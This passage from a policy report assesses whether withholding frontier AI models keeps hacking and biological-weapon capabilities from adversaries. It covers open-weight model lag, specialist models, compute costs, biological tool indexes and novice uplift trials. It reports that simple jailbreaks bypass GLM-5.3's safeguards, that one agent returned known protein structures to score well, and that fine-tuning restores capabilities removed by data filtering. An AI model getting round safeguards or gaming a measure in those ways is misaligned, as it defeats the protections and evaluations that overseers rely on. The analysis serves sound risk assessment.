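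### What narrow training adds

AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all used general models, so their experiments show what a specialised system can do, but not what a builder gains by training a model for one task. Two studies of harmless security work provide some evidence about that gain.

In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained six open-weight models to place decoys in a computer network. A decoy looks like a real machine or service, and anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Whenever a machine leaves the network, the possible attack routes change and the defender has to reconsider where to put the decoys. The researchers found the best placements with an ordinary mathematical solver, then trained the models on about 1,050 of its answers.

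Each plan's score is how much an ideal attacker could gain compared with the best possible defence, so lower is better. Training improved Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, from 598 to 217. The best of four cheaper commercial models, none specially trained, scored 511, which is worse than the 480 from choosing among the possible placements at random. Five of the six trained models beat all four commercial ones.

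The solver scored 9 and took a tenth of a second, while Mistral-7B took almost three seconds. Even the best of the trained models produced a valid answer only 72 per cent of the time. The training and test cases also came from the same set of networks, with different machines removed, which probably helped the trained models. Still, a thousand examples were enough for a small model to outperform larger ones that had not been trained on the task.

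Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, trained CyberPal 2.0, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, for defensive work. In one test, models had to match the description of a flaw to its standard category. Training raised the smallest model's score from 50 to 81 per cent. The largest scored 87 per cent and came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini and Google's Sec-Gemini v1.

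Those rival models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also work for IBM, which developed CyberPal. The gains were uneven. On a broad exam of 2,000 security questions, the smallest model improved by less than half a point and the largest lost about one point. Training helped most with tasks such as assigning categories, where the model could learn a fixed set of possible answers.

XBOW asked models to judge whether a command was safe to run on a customer's website. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had no extra training for the task, but XBOW had carefully adapted its instructions. It was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 78 per cent for Mythos.

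### Which stages a specialist can cover

A specialist model can readily learn to recognise familiar kinds of flaw in a short piece of code, because the input is short, the possible answers are limited, and public records of past flaws supply examples. Small general models can often do this already, and the decoy and CyberPal results suggest that training would improve them.

A specialist can also reject false alarms if software can confirm the flaw. For memory errors, the specialist has to produce an input that triggers the suspected flaw. Yang and colleagues' specialist did this for 58 per cent of the known flaws in its test. Small models have been unreliable where no program can check the answer, so the adversary needs a stronger model or an expert to review the findings.

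Whether a cheap scanner is good enough depends on the target. A criminal who will accept a flaw in any popular program can scan many programs and doesn't need to find every flaw. A spy agency that wants to break into one ministry's mail server needs a flaw in the software on that server. If a cheap scanner finds one flaw in five, and the software has three usable flaws, the agency has about an even chance of finding none (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

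Building exploits for well-defended software has so far needed broad ability. When Mythos gained full control on ExploitBench, it typically took between 110 and 200 rounds of reasoning and action. It had to understand unfamiliar code, make a plan, test it and revise the plan when it failed. Narrow training has worked for simpler building tasks that repeat one pattern, such as Dante-7B's, but no small specialist has matched a frontier model at the harder work.

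A major state can fill that gap with the experts it already employs to write exploits, giving them the flaws its cheaper models find. Likewise, 360 combines models with human security expertise. For such a state, premise 2 has to hold only for the stages before exploit building, though its experts will work far more slowly than a model that delivers an exploit overnight. A small criminal group with no such expert could run the same scanner and still be unable to use most of the flaws it found.

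## How far downloadable models trail the frontier

A criminal group that cannot write its own exploits may only have to wait until someone publishes a model that can. If Anthropic withholds Mythos in April and an equally good open-weight model appears in September, the restriction denies the group that capability for five months. In the cost test, b (the cost of the next-best route) is undefined until September and then roughly equals the cost of running the new model.

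An adversary who builds on an open-weight model starts from that model's level, so a restriction can keep a frontier capability from them for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind. Someone who jailbreaks or steals the closed model gets the capability sooner. Skilled fine-tuning can also shorten the delay, as when Yang and colleagues nearly doubled an open-weight model's success at reproducing known flaws.

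Defenders can use this lag to prepare while most attackers lack the capability, but only once defenders have access themselves. If the lag is six months and a developer takes two months to give defenders access, they have four months to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them.

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. It first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five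 months older.

The other test was an attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking.

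AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's model was further behind than that on the simulated network, but an adversary can choose the better of the two models.

Every model had the same token limit, but prices differed widely. A run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in each comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. Repeated runs help if the failures are due to chance, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

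AISI did not try to tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also could not tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. These omissions make the attack easier for both open and closed models, so they probably distort estimates of the lag less than estimates of the danger to a real company.

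### Kimi K3 and the last steps of an attack

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July 2026. On the same simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 cases, compared with an average of 20 for the best closed models. The American models ran without their safeguards, so the comparison shows what a restriction withholds rather than what an ordinary customer could get.

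The size of the lag depends on the test. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack, and Kimi K3 completed it just over three months later. But Mythos Preview also gained full control in 18 of the ExploitBench cases, which Kimi K3 had not yet done in any. The lag for that skill was therefore already longer than three months, though its full length was not yet known.

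Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. The published figures therefore leave out the capabilities that open-weight models still lack, which are the ones that restrictions can best keep from adversaries.

An average score can hide such a gap. Kimi K3 still scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, because the test gives credit for partial progress. An attacker who needs to take over a machine gets little from an exploit that stops partway. The score on AISI's 70 narrow tasks could also hide a gap, since a model that solved everything except the eight expert tasks would still score 89 per cent. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 on the expert tasks, but eight tasks are too few to rule out a gap.

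Two models can look almost equal on short tasks and be far apart on a complete attack, because small differences in skill compound over many steps. Suppose all 32 steps on the network were equally hard and one failure ended the run. A model that succeeded at each step 93 per cent of the time would complete about one run in ten (0.93³² ≈ 0.10). At 99 per cent a step, it would complete about seven in ten (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). These completion rates are close to the results for Kimi K3 and the best closed model, though real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry.

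Clark offers another explanation in *Import AI 465*. He suspects that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones, and that Moonshot AI may have tuned Kimi K3 to popular tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers of open-weight models. His explanation and the arithmetic above both fit the larger gap on long attacks, and AISI's results cannot distinguish between them.

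### Other estimates

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. CAISI still judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking.

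According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate that open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months in hacking. It also found that the length of task the best models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as closed models could.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking tests into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the results. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and by October the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

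Epoch AI seems to count from those spring releases to mid-October, when it published its estimate. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and released it in September, so by AISI's method it was five or six months behind GPT-5.4. That is within AISI's range for GLM-5.2, so Epoch AI's higher figure is not evidence that the lag has grown.

The table also includes earlier estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's work on the subject.

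| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | models from January to September 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | general ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
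| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | assembling furniture from photographs | about 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Every estimate puts open-weight models between three and seven months behind the frontier, except AISI's figures for 2025. Epoch AI's figures suggest that these models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest otherwise.

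This assumes the adversary can run the best open-weight model. A person limited to a home computer has to wait for a smaller model to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### After the jump in April

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI's earlier post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, shows why. It measures each model by the length of task it can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models.

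At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. AISI could not say how far above, because the two models could already solve nearly all of its tests. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

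A jump of this kind can make the old lag a poor guide to how long open models will take to catch up. Suppose closed models can do two-hour tasks, open models can do one-hour tasks, and both task lengths double every 4.7 months, so the lag is 4.7 months. If a new closed model jumps to 16-hour tasks, open models need four doublings to match it, which would take almost 19 months at the old pace. But they may speed up, since their developers now know the jump is possible and may be able to distil the new model.

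Open-weight developers caught up quickly on one important skill, building complete exploits, which GLM-5.3 could do about five months after Mythos Preview. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

Mozilla publishes fixes for Firefox before users receive them in an update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes alone to produce working exploits for six recent versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The $1,000 that RAND assigns to an amateur would pay for about one exploit, and the $10,000 it assigns to the next level of attacker would pay for about ten. Preparation time is less useful to defenders when a published fix can lead an attacker to the flaw before users have installed the fix.

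GLM-5.3 could build exploits by September, but less well than the closed models. According to Z.ai figures reported by eWeek, it built 130 exploits on ExploitGym, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 built 247. The older Mythos Preview built 157 in the benchmark's own tests, though the conditions may have differed. In October, GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Withholding Mythos Preview thus kept exploit building from users of open-weight models for about five months, and kept a model of its full strength from them for longer.

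On CyberGym, by contrast, GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 83 and 85 per cent, perhaps because the test has become too easy to separate them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits only the models of a certain period, so it is a mistake to measure all models with one fixed set. Once the leading models can solve most of a test, they cannot extend their lead on it, so other models appear to be catching up even if the leaders are improving just as fast on harder work.

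### The Astra models on a harder network

Closed frontier models have improved a lot since Kimi K3. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent in July. OpenAI ran the test itself and may have used a different set-up from CAISI's.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a harder test than The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network whose designers planted a route for the attacker. AISI built Zero Energy with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and gave it stronger security controls and no planted route. Zero Energy's designers had considered likely attacks and reviewed the network's security, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both Astra models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6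 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The model had some help, since AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start.

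Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found limits to the model's abilities that AISI's test could not detect. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not break into any that were fully hardened. It scored 52 per cent on tests of evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Evasion matters a good deal on a real network, where a security team may be watching.

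AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so its result does not yet show how far open-weight models trail. If they stay four to seven months behind, one should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Catching up could take longer if Astra was another jump like the one in April. A longer lag would make restricting Astra's hacking skills more useful to defenders, provided that nobody jailbreaks or steals the model first.

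### Cheaper computing

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why capabilities spread even when nobody publishes a model. Chips do more operations per dollar each year, and better training methods need fewer operations to reach the same result. Training a model to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

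This has two consequences, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the richest developers move further ahead while everyone else reaches the level those developers had before.

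The image example allows a rough calculation. A 200-fold fall over four years is about 3.8-fold a year. If a model costs C to train today and an adversary has a budget of B, the adversary can afford to train an equally good one after t years, where:

**t = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(3.8)**

A smaller state with $10 million would have to wait about 1.7 years to afford a model that costs $100 million today, and an individual with $10,000 would have to wait about seven. By the time the smaller state can afford it, the original developer can spend the same $100 million on a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start. Costs may not fall at the same rate for language models as for image models, but Pilz and colleagues cite one similar case, in which the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier.

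These waits are much longer than the lag of three to seven months because the calculation assumes that adversaries train their own models from scratch. Pilz and colleagues make the same assumption, but they point out that publishing a model's parameters spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly. An individual who would need seven years to catch up through cheaper computing can do so in months by downloading models from Z.ai and Moonshot AI. An adversary with a small budget therefore depends far more on what companies publish than on the price of chips.

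The model also assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns of better training methods at the same time. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, both of which widen the gap.

How much the gap matters depends on the task. Sometimes a small improvement in performance unlocks a new ability, which only the leading models have until others reach the same threshold. Exploit building looked like this in April 2026. Other tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Recognising a familiar kind of flaw in a short piece of code may be close to that ceiling, since several small models already do it. For tasks like these, restricting frontier models soon stops limiting what adversaries can do, because downloadable models catch up.

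Prices for using AI have fallen faster still. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That rate tracks what people pay for answers from existing models, not what developers pay to train new ones, so it doesn't show how fast the cost of making a harmful model is falling. The scores also come from general tests of subjects such as science, and the price leaves out the specialist's time, which was most of the cost of Dante-7B.

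The 13-fold fall makes attacks cheaper once a model can carry them out. At that rate, GLM-5.2's $46 run on the simulated network would cost about $3.50 a year later, but it would still end, on average, around step 11 of 32.

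## Narrow models in biology

Biologists train many of their specialist models from scratch on DNA sequences, protein structures and similar data, whereas specialist hacking models usually start from a general model that can already program. Biologists also often publish their models for anyone to download. These models propose or assess biological designs without depending on a chatbot, so a chatbot that refuses questions about dangerous pathogens does nothing to stop people from using them. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues provided an early warning when they reversed the purpose of a drug-discovery model and it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* still cites this result.

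An adversary can therefore meet premise 1 more easily in biology than in hacking. But a biological design can cause harm only after someone makes it in a laboratory, and many people could not do that without help.

### Computing and data

The largest version of Evo 2, the model trained on genomes, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter gives:

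**6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

That is about 1/45 of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest general models of 2025 probably passed. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported using about 10²⁴ FLOP to train the largest version of its protein model, ESM3. *Scale up Training*, a chapter of an online book on biological language models, describes a smaller DNA model, AIDO.DNA-7B, which its developers trained on 256 H100 chips for eight days.

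The prices below assume $3 per chip-hour and the same 40 per cent efficiency as the estimate for Dante-7B. They exclude salaries, data collection and failed runs.

| Model | Training data | Training computing (FLOP) | Rough price of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDO.DNA-7B | 10.6 billion letters of DNA | about 7 × 10²² | $150,000 |
| ESM3, largest version | 771 billion tokens describing proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $2.2 million |
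| Evo 2, largest version | 9.3 trillion letters of DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | $4.7 million |
| Largest general models of 2025 | text, code and images | 10²⁶ or more | $210 million or more |

A smaller state with the $1 million to $10 million budget RAND describes could pay to train any of the three biological models. It would not need to train Evo 2, because the developers published the weights, but EvolutionaryScale published only a small version of ESM3.

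Many useful tools are smaller still. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models, such as ESM, use about ten times as much training computing as specialised protein models such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape. Growth in the largest biological models has also been less sustained than in general ones. Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found that computing grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021, then slowed notably. A builder with a modest budget therefore has less catching up to do.

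Rules that rely on computing thresholds may miss these tools. A former American executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. AIDO.DNA-7B would probably have fallen just below that threshold. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the British research organisation GovAI, calls it an open question how well training compute predicts what a biological tool can do.

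Data may be a tighter limit. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Public databases contain millions of viral sequences, but few come with laboratory measurements of how the virus behaves. A model can learn what natural sequences look like from the sequences alone, but it needs such measurements to learn reliably how changing a sequence would affect the virus.

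### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the biological tools with the most potential for misuse (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, mostly from the scientific literature and partly from experts' suggestions. They judged that 367 might be at the frontier of their field, and chose 57 of those to cover a range of tasks and designs. They rated each of the 57 on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

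RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as Red, the highest rating, and 15 as Amber, the middle rating. Zakaria reports that more than 60 per cent of the highest-rated tools were open source, or at least eight of the 13. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a post about the International AI Safety Report, reports that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

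The researchers selected the 57 tools for being advanced, so the share rated Red is a poor guide to biological tools in general. The index does not name the tools assessed (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). This keeps adversaries from using it to find tools, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. The index also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building a continuously updated version.

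No single government could restrict all of these tools. Developers in 76 countries made the full set of 1,131, and the 57 finalists came from 24 countries. The United States and China together could still restrict much of the field, since Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that they account for most of the models in its own database.

### Rebuilding a withheld tool

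*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the American non-profit NTI, recommends vetting users, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Vetting fails if outsiders can rebuild a tool from its published description.

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether general coding agents could rebuild published biology tools. For each tool, the researchers gave four agents the training data, 12 hours on one mid-range chip and either the full paper or only its abstract, but no internet access. They then compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one main measure from the paper.

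The simplest of the three tools designs molecules, and its developers have never released its code. All four agents came within about 2 per cent of its score on average, even when they had only the abstract. The second tool, ProteinMPNN, proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape. The table shows the average of three attempts as a percentage of the published tool's score.

| Agent's model | Abstract only | Full paper |
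|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | 91 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 87 | 92 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 68 | 77 |

The agents scored five to nine points lower without the full paper, so secrecy about methods gave only modest protection. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well only because it returned known structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 60 per cent, but nearly all of its structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins.

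An attempt cost about $13 for the simplest tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3, including the agent's fees. An adversary would find these prices harder to match, because the researchers supplied the right data and a way to check progress. The agents may also have memorized published code for the two protein tools. Larger tools would cost much more to train. A tool that scores above 100 is not necessarily better overall, because the agent put more effort into that one measure.

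Limits on general models are therefore slightly relevant to narrow ones. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the work. But Kimi K3, which anyone with enough hardware can run, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ProteinMPNN. An adversary refused by Anthropic could switch to Kimi K3 and lose little on a tool as complex as ProteinMPNN.

### Designs and laboratory skill

A narrow biological model gives its user candidate designs. If it proposes 100 proteins, someone still has to judge which are worth making, obtain materials, make and test the proteins, and work out why the first attempts failed. A general model can help plan that work, explain unfamiliar steps and suggest what went wrong.

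The second kind of help is scarcer for a novice. A person who cannot make any of the 100 proteins gains nothing from another thousand designs. A state laboratory already employs people who can do the work, so it gains more from a design its scientists could not have found by established methods, or from data nobody else has. GovAI makes a similar distinction, saying that some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible rather than lower the skill an attacker needs. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center consider lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk.

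General models are also starting to operate the narrow ones. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) found that general agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which might let less skilled people use those tools. Automation may eventually replace some manual skill too. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), a data scientist describes a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

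The distinction between novices and states matters for premise 3, on who can do the gravest harm. States may have little use for the worst biological weapons because, according to a summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), an agent that can cause a pandemic is hard to aim and would expose the attacker's own population unless those people had been vaccinated first. This would not deter a small group that wanted indiscriminate harm. If a general model could make such a group capable of producing such a weapon, premise 3 would fail in biology even though it might hold for hacking.

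ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports a policy analysis that draws a similar distinction. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state programme. Restricting access to frontier AI is a way of cutting off information, so its value depends heavily on how much general models help people with little training.

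### Trials with novices

Two studies published in February 2026 gave very different answers, largely because one took place at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight groups of biology questions and computing tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training did the computing tasks, either with models or with only the internet. Novices with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

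Novices using models beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert results were available. The experts used the internet but no AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Safeguards were a weak obstacle, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. In the cost test, d was close to zero for these users in 2025.

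*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with certain safety filters switched off. Participants worked individually in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that stood in for parts of a complex virology procedure. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

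Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

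So few people finished that the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The mid-2025 models might therefore have given novices no help or more than doubled their success, but they probably did not triple it.

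The trial's estimated gain for completing all three core tasks was only 1.3-fold, no larger than for a single task. Small gains on each task would multiply over a whole project if the tasks were independent. For example, raising the success rate on each of five independent steps from 50 to 70 per cent would raise the share of projects finished from about 3 per cent (0.5⁵) to about 17 per cent (0.7⁵). In the trial, participants who succeeded at one task may have been more likely to succeed at the next, in which case the tasks were not independent.

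The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Success in the trial, with or without AI, therefore did not show that a participant could cause harm.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that poor choices made before the laboratory work also contributed to the result, which many observers had taken as evidence that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. In one task, participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 29 started the laboratory stage with choices that could work. Twelve of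 those 29 succeeded, so their success rate at that stage could have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by 12 out of 56.

The models' bad advice partly caused the wrong choices, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. They expect later trials to find a larger benefit, but they tested only the newer models' advice and did not put new participants in a laboratory. Some people who chose wrongly might have failed at the manual work even if they had chosen correctly.

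Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience as a safeguard. They argue from their own laboratory careers that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. If the manual skills are easy to learn, good advice from a model could be the missing part, which would strengthen the case for restricting access. But a determined person might also manage with textbooks and videos, which would weaken it.

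The evidence supports restricting this kind of help mainly as a precaution. The best laboratory trial found little benefit from models that are now well over a year old, and the reasons for that result apply less now that models have improved.

### Leaving data out of general models

Open-weight models may soon give novices the same help as closed ones, as OpenAI's worst-case study suggested. A developer can try to prevent this by keeping the dangerous material out of its open-weight model's training data.

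*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched the training data for words linked to biological threats. In the strict version, the researchers removed every document that contained two or more of these words, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In another version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

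The researchers then trained the filtered models, as an adversary might, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had left out. The models' knowledge of the subject stayed well below the unfiltered model's through 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, had usually failed within several hundred steps.

A determined adversary could train for much longer and on more data. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and used less than a thousandth as much text as the model's original training. The result suggests that filtering makes dangerous knowledge more expensive for an individual to restore, but it does not show how well a filtered model would resist a laboratory with $1 million and its own data.

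Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, which a model with web search might find itself. A second safeguard made them much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a novice may need the model to explain the passage or apply it to a failed experiment.

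The test measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of a standard set correctly. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it learned. Filtering one model also gives no protection if another developer releases an equally capable unfiltered model.

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left some sensitive data out of their biological models' training too, but according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a capable coding agent can restore part of the lost capability by fine-tuning the models.

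### Controlling the most sensitive data

If developers cannot rely on filtering each model, governments and research funders could limit access to the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of protection for pathogen data, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and the strictest rules would cover the small part that links a pathogen's genetic sequence to dangerous properties. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, and *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) compares the proposal to the protection of sensitive health records.

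The case for controlling data has grown stronger as computing and programming have become cheaper. In the ReproBAIT tests, an agent could write and train a tool for $19, but only because the researchers gave it the data. An agent cannot quickly produce measurements that take a laboratory years to make. Controls on data would therefore raise b, the price of the next-best route, for anyone who could not make the measurements themselves. A state laboratory could make its own, so controls would at most add delay and expense for a state.

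Scientists have good reasons to object to controls on biological data. The U.S. National Academies' review *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) treats research data as a public good, and AlphaFold could not have been built without a large public database. Judd (2026) argues in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that American biological data is already split among incompatible systems, which harms both science and security. Poorly designed controls would add to that problem, but Judd proposes a form of managed access that would make data easier to combine.

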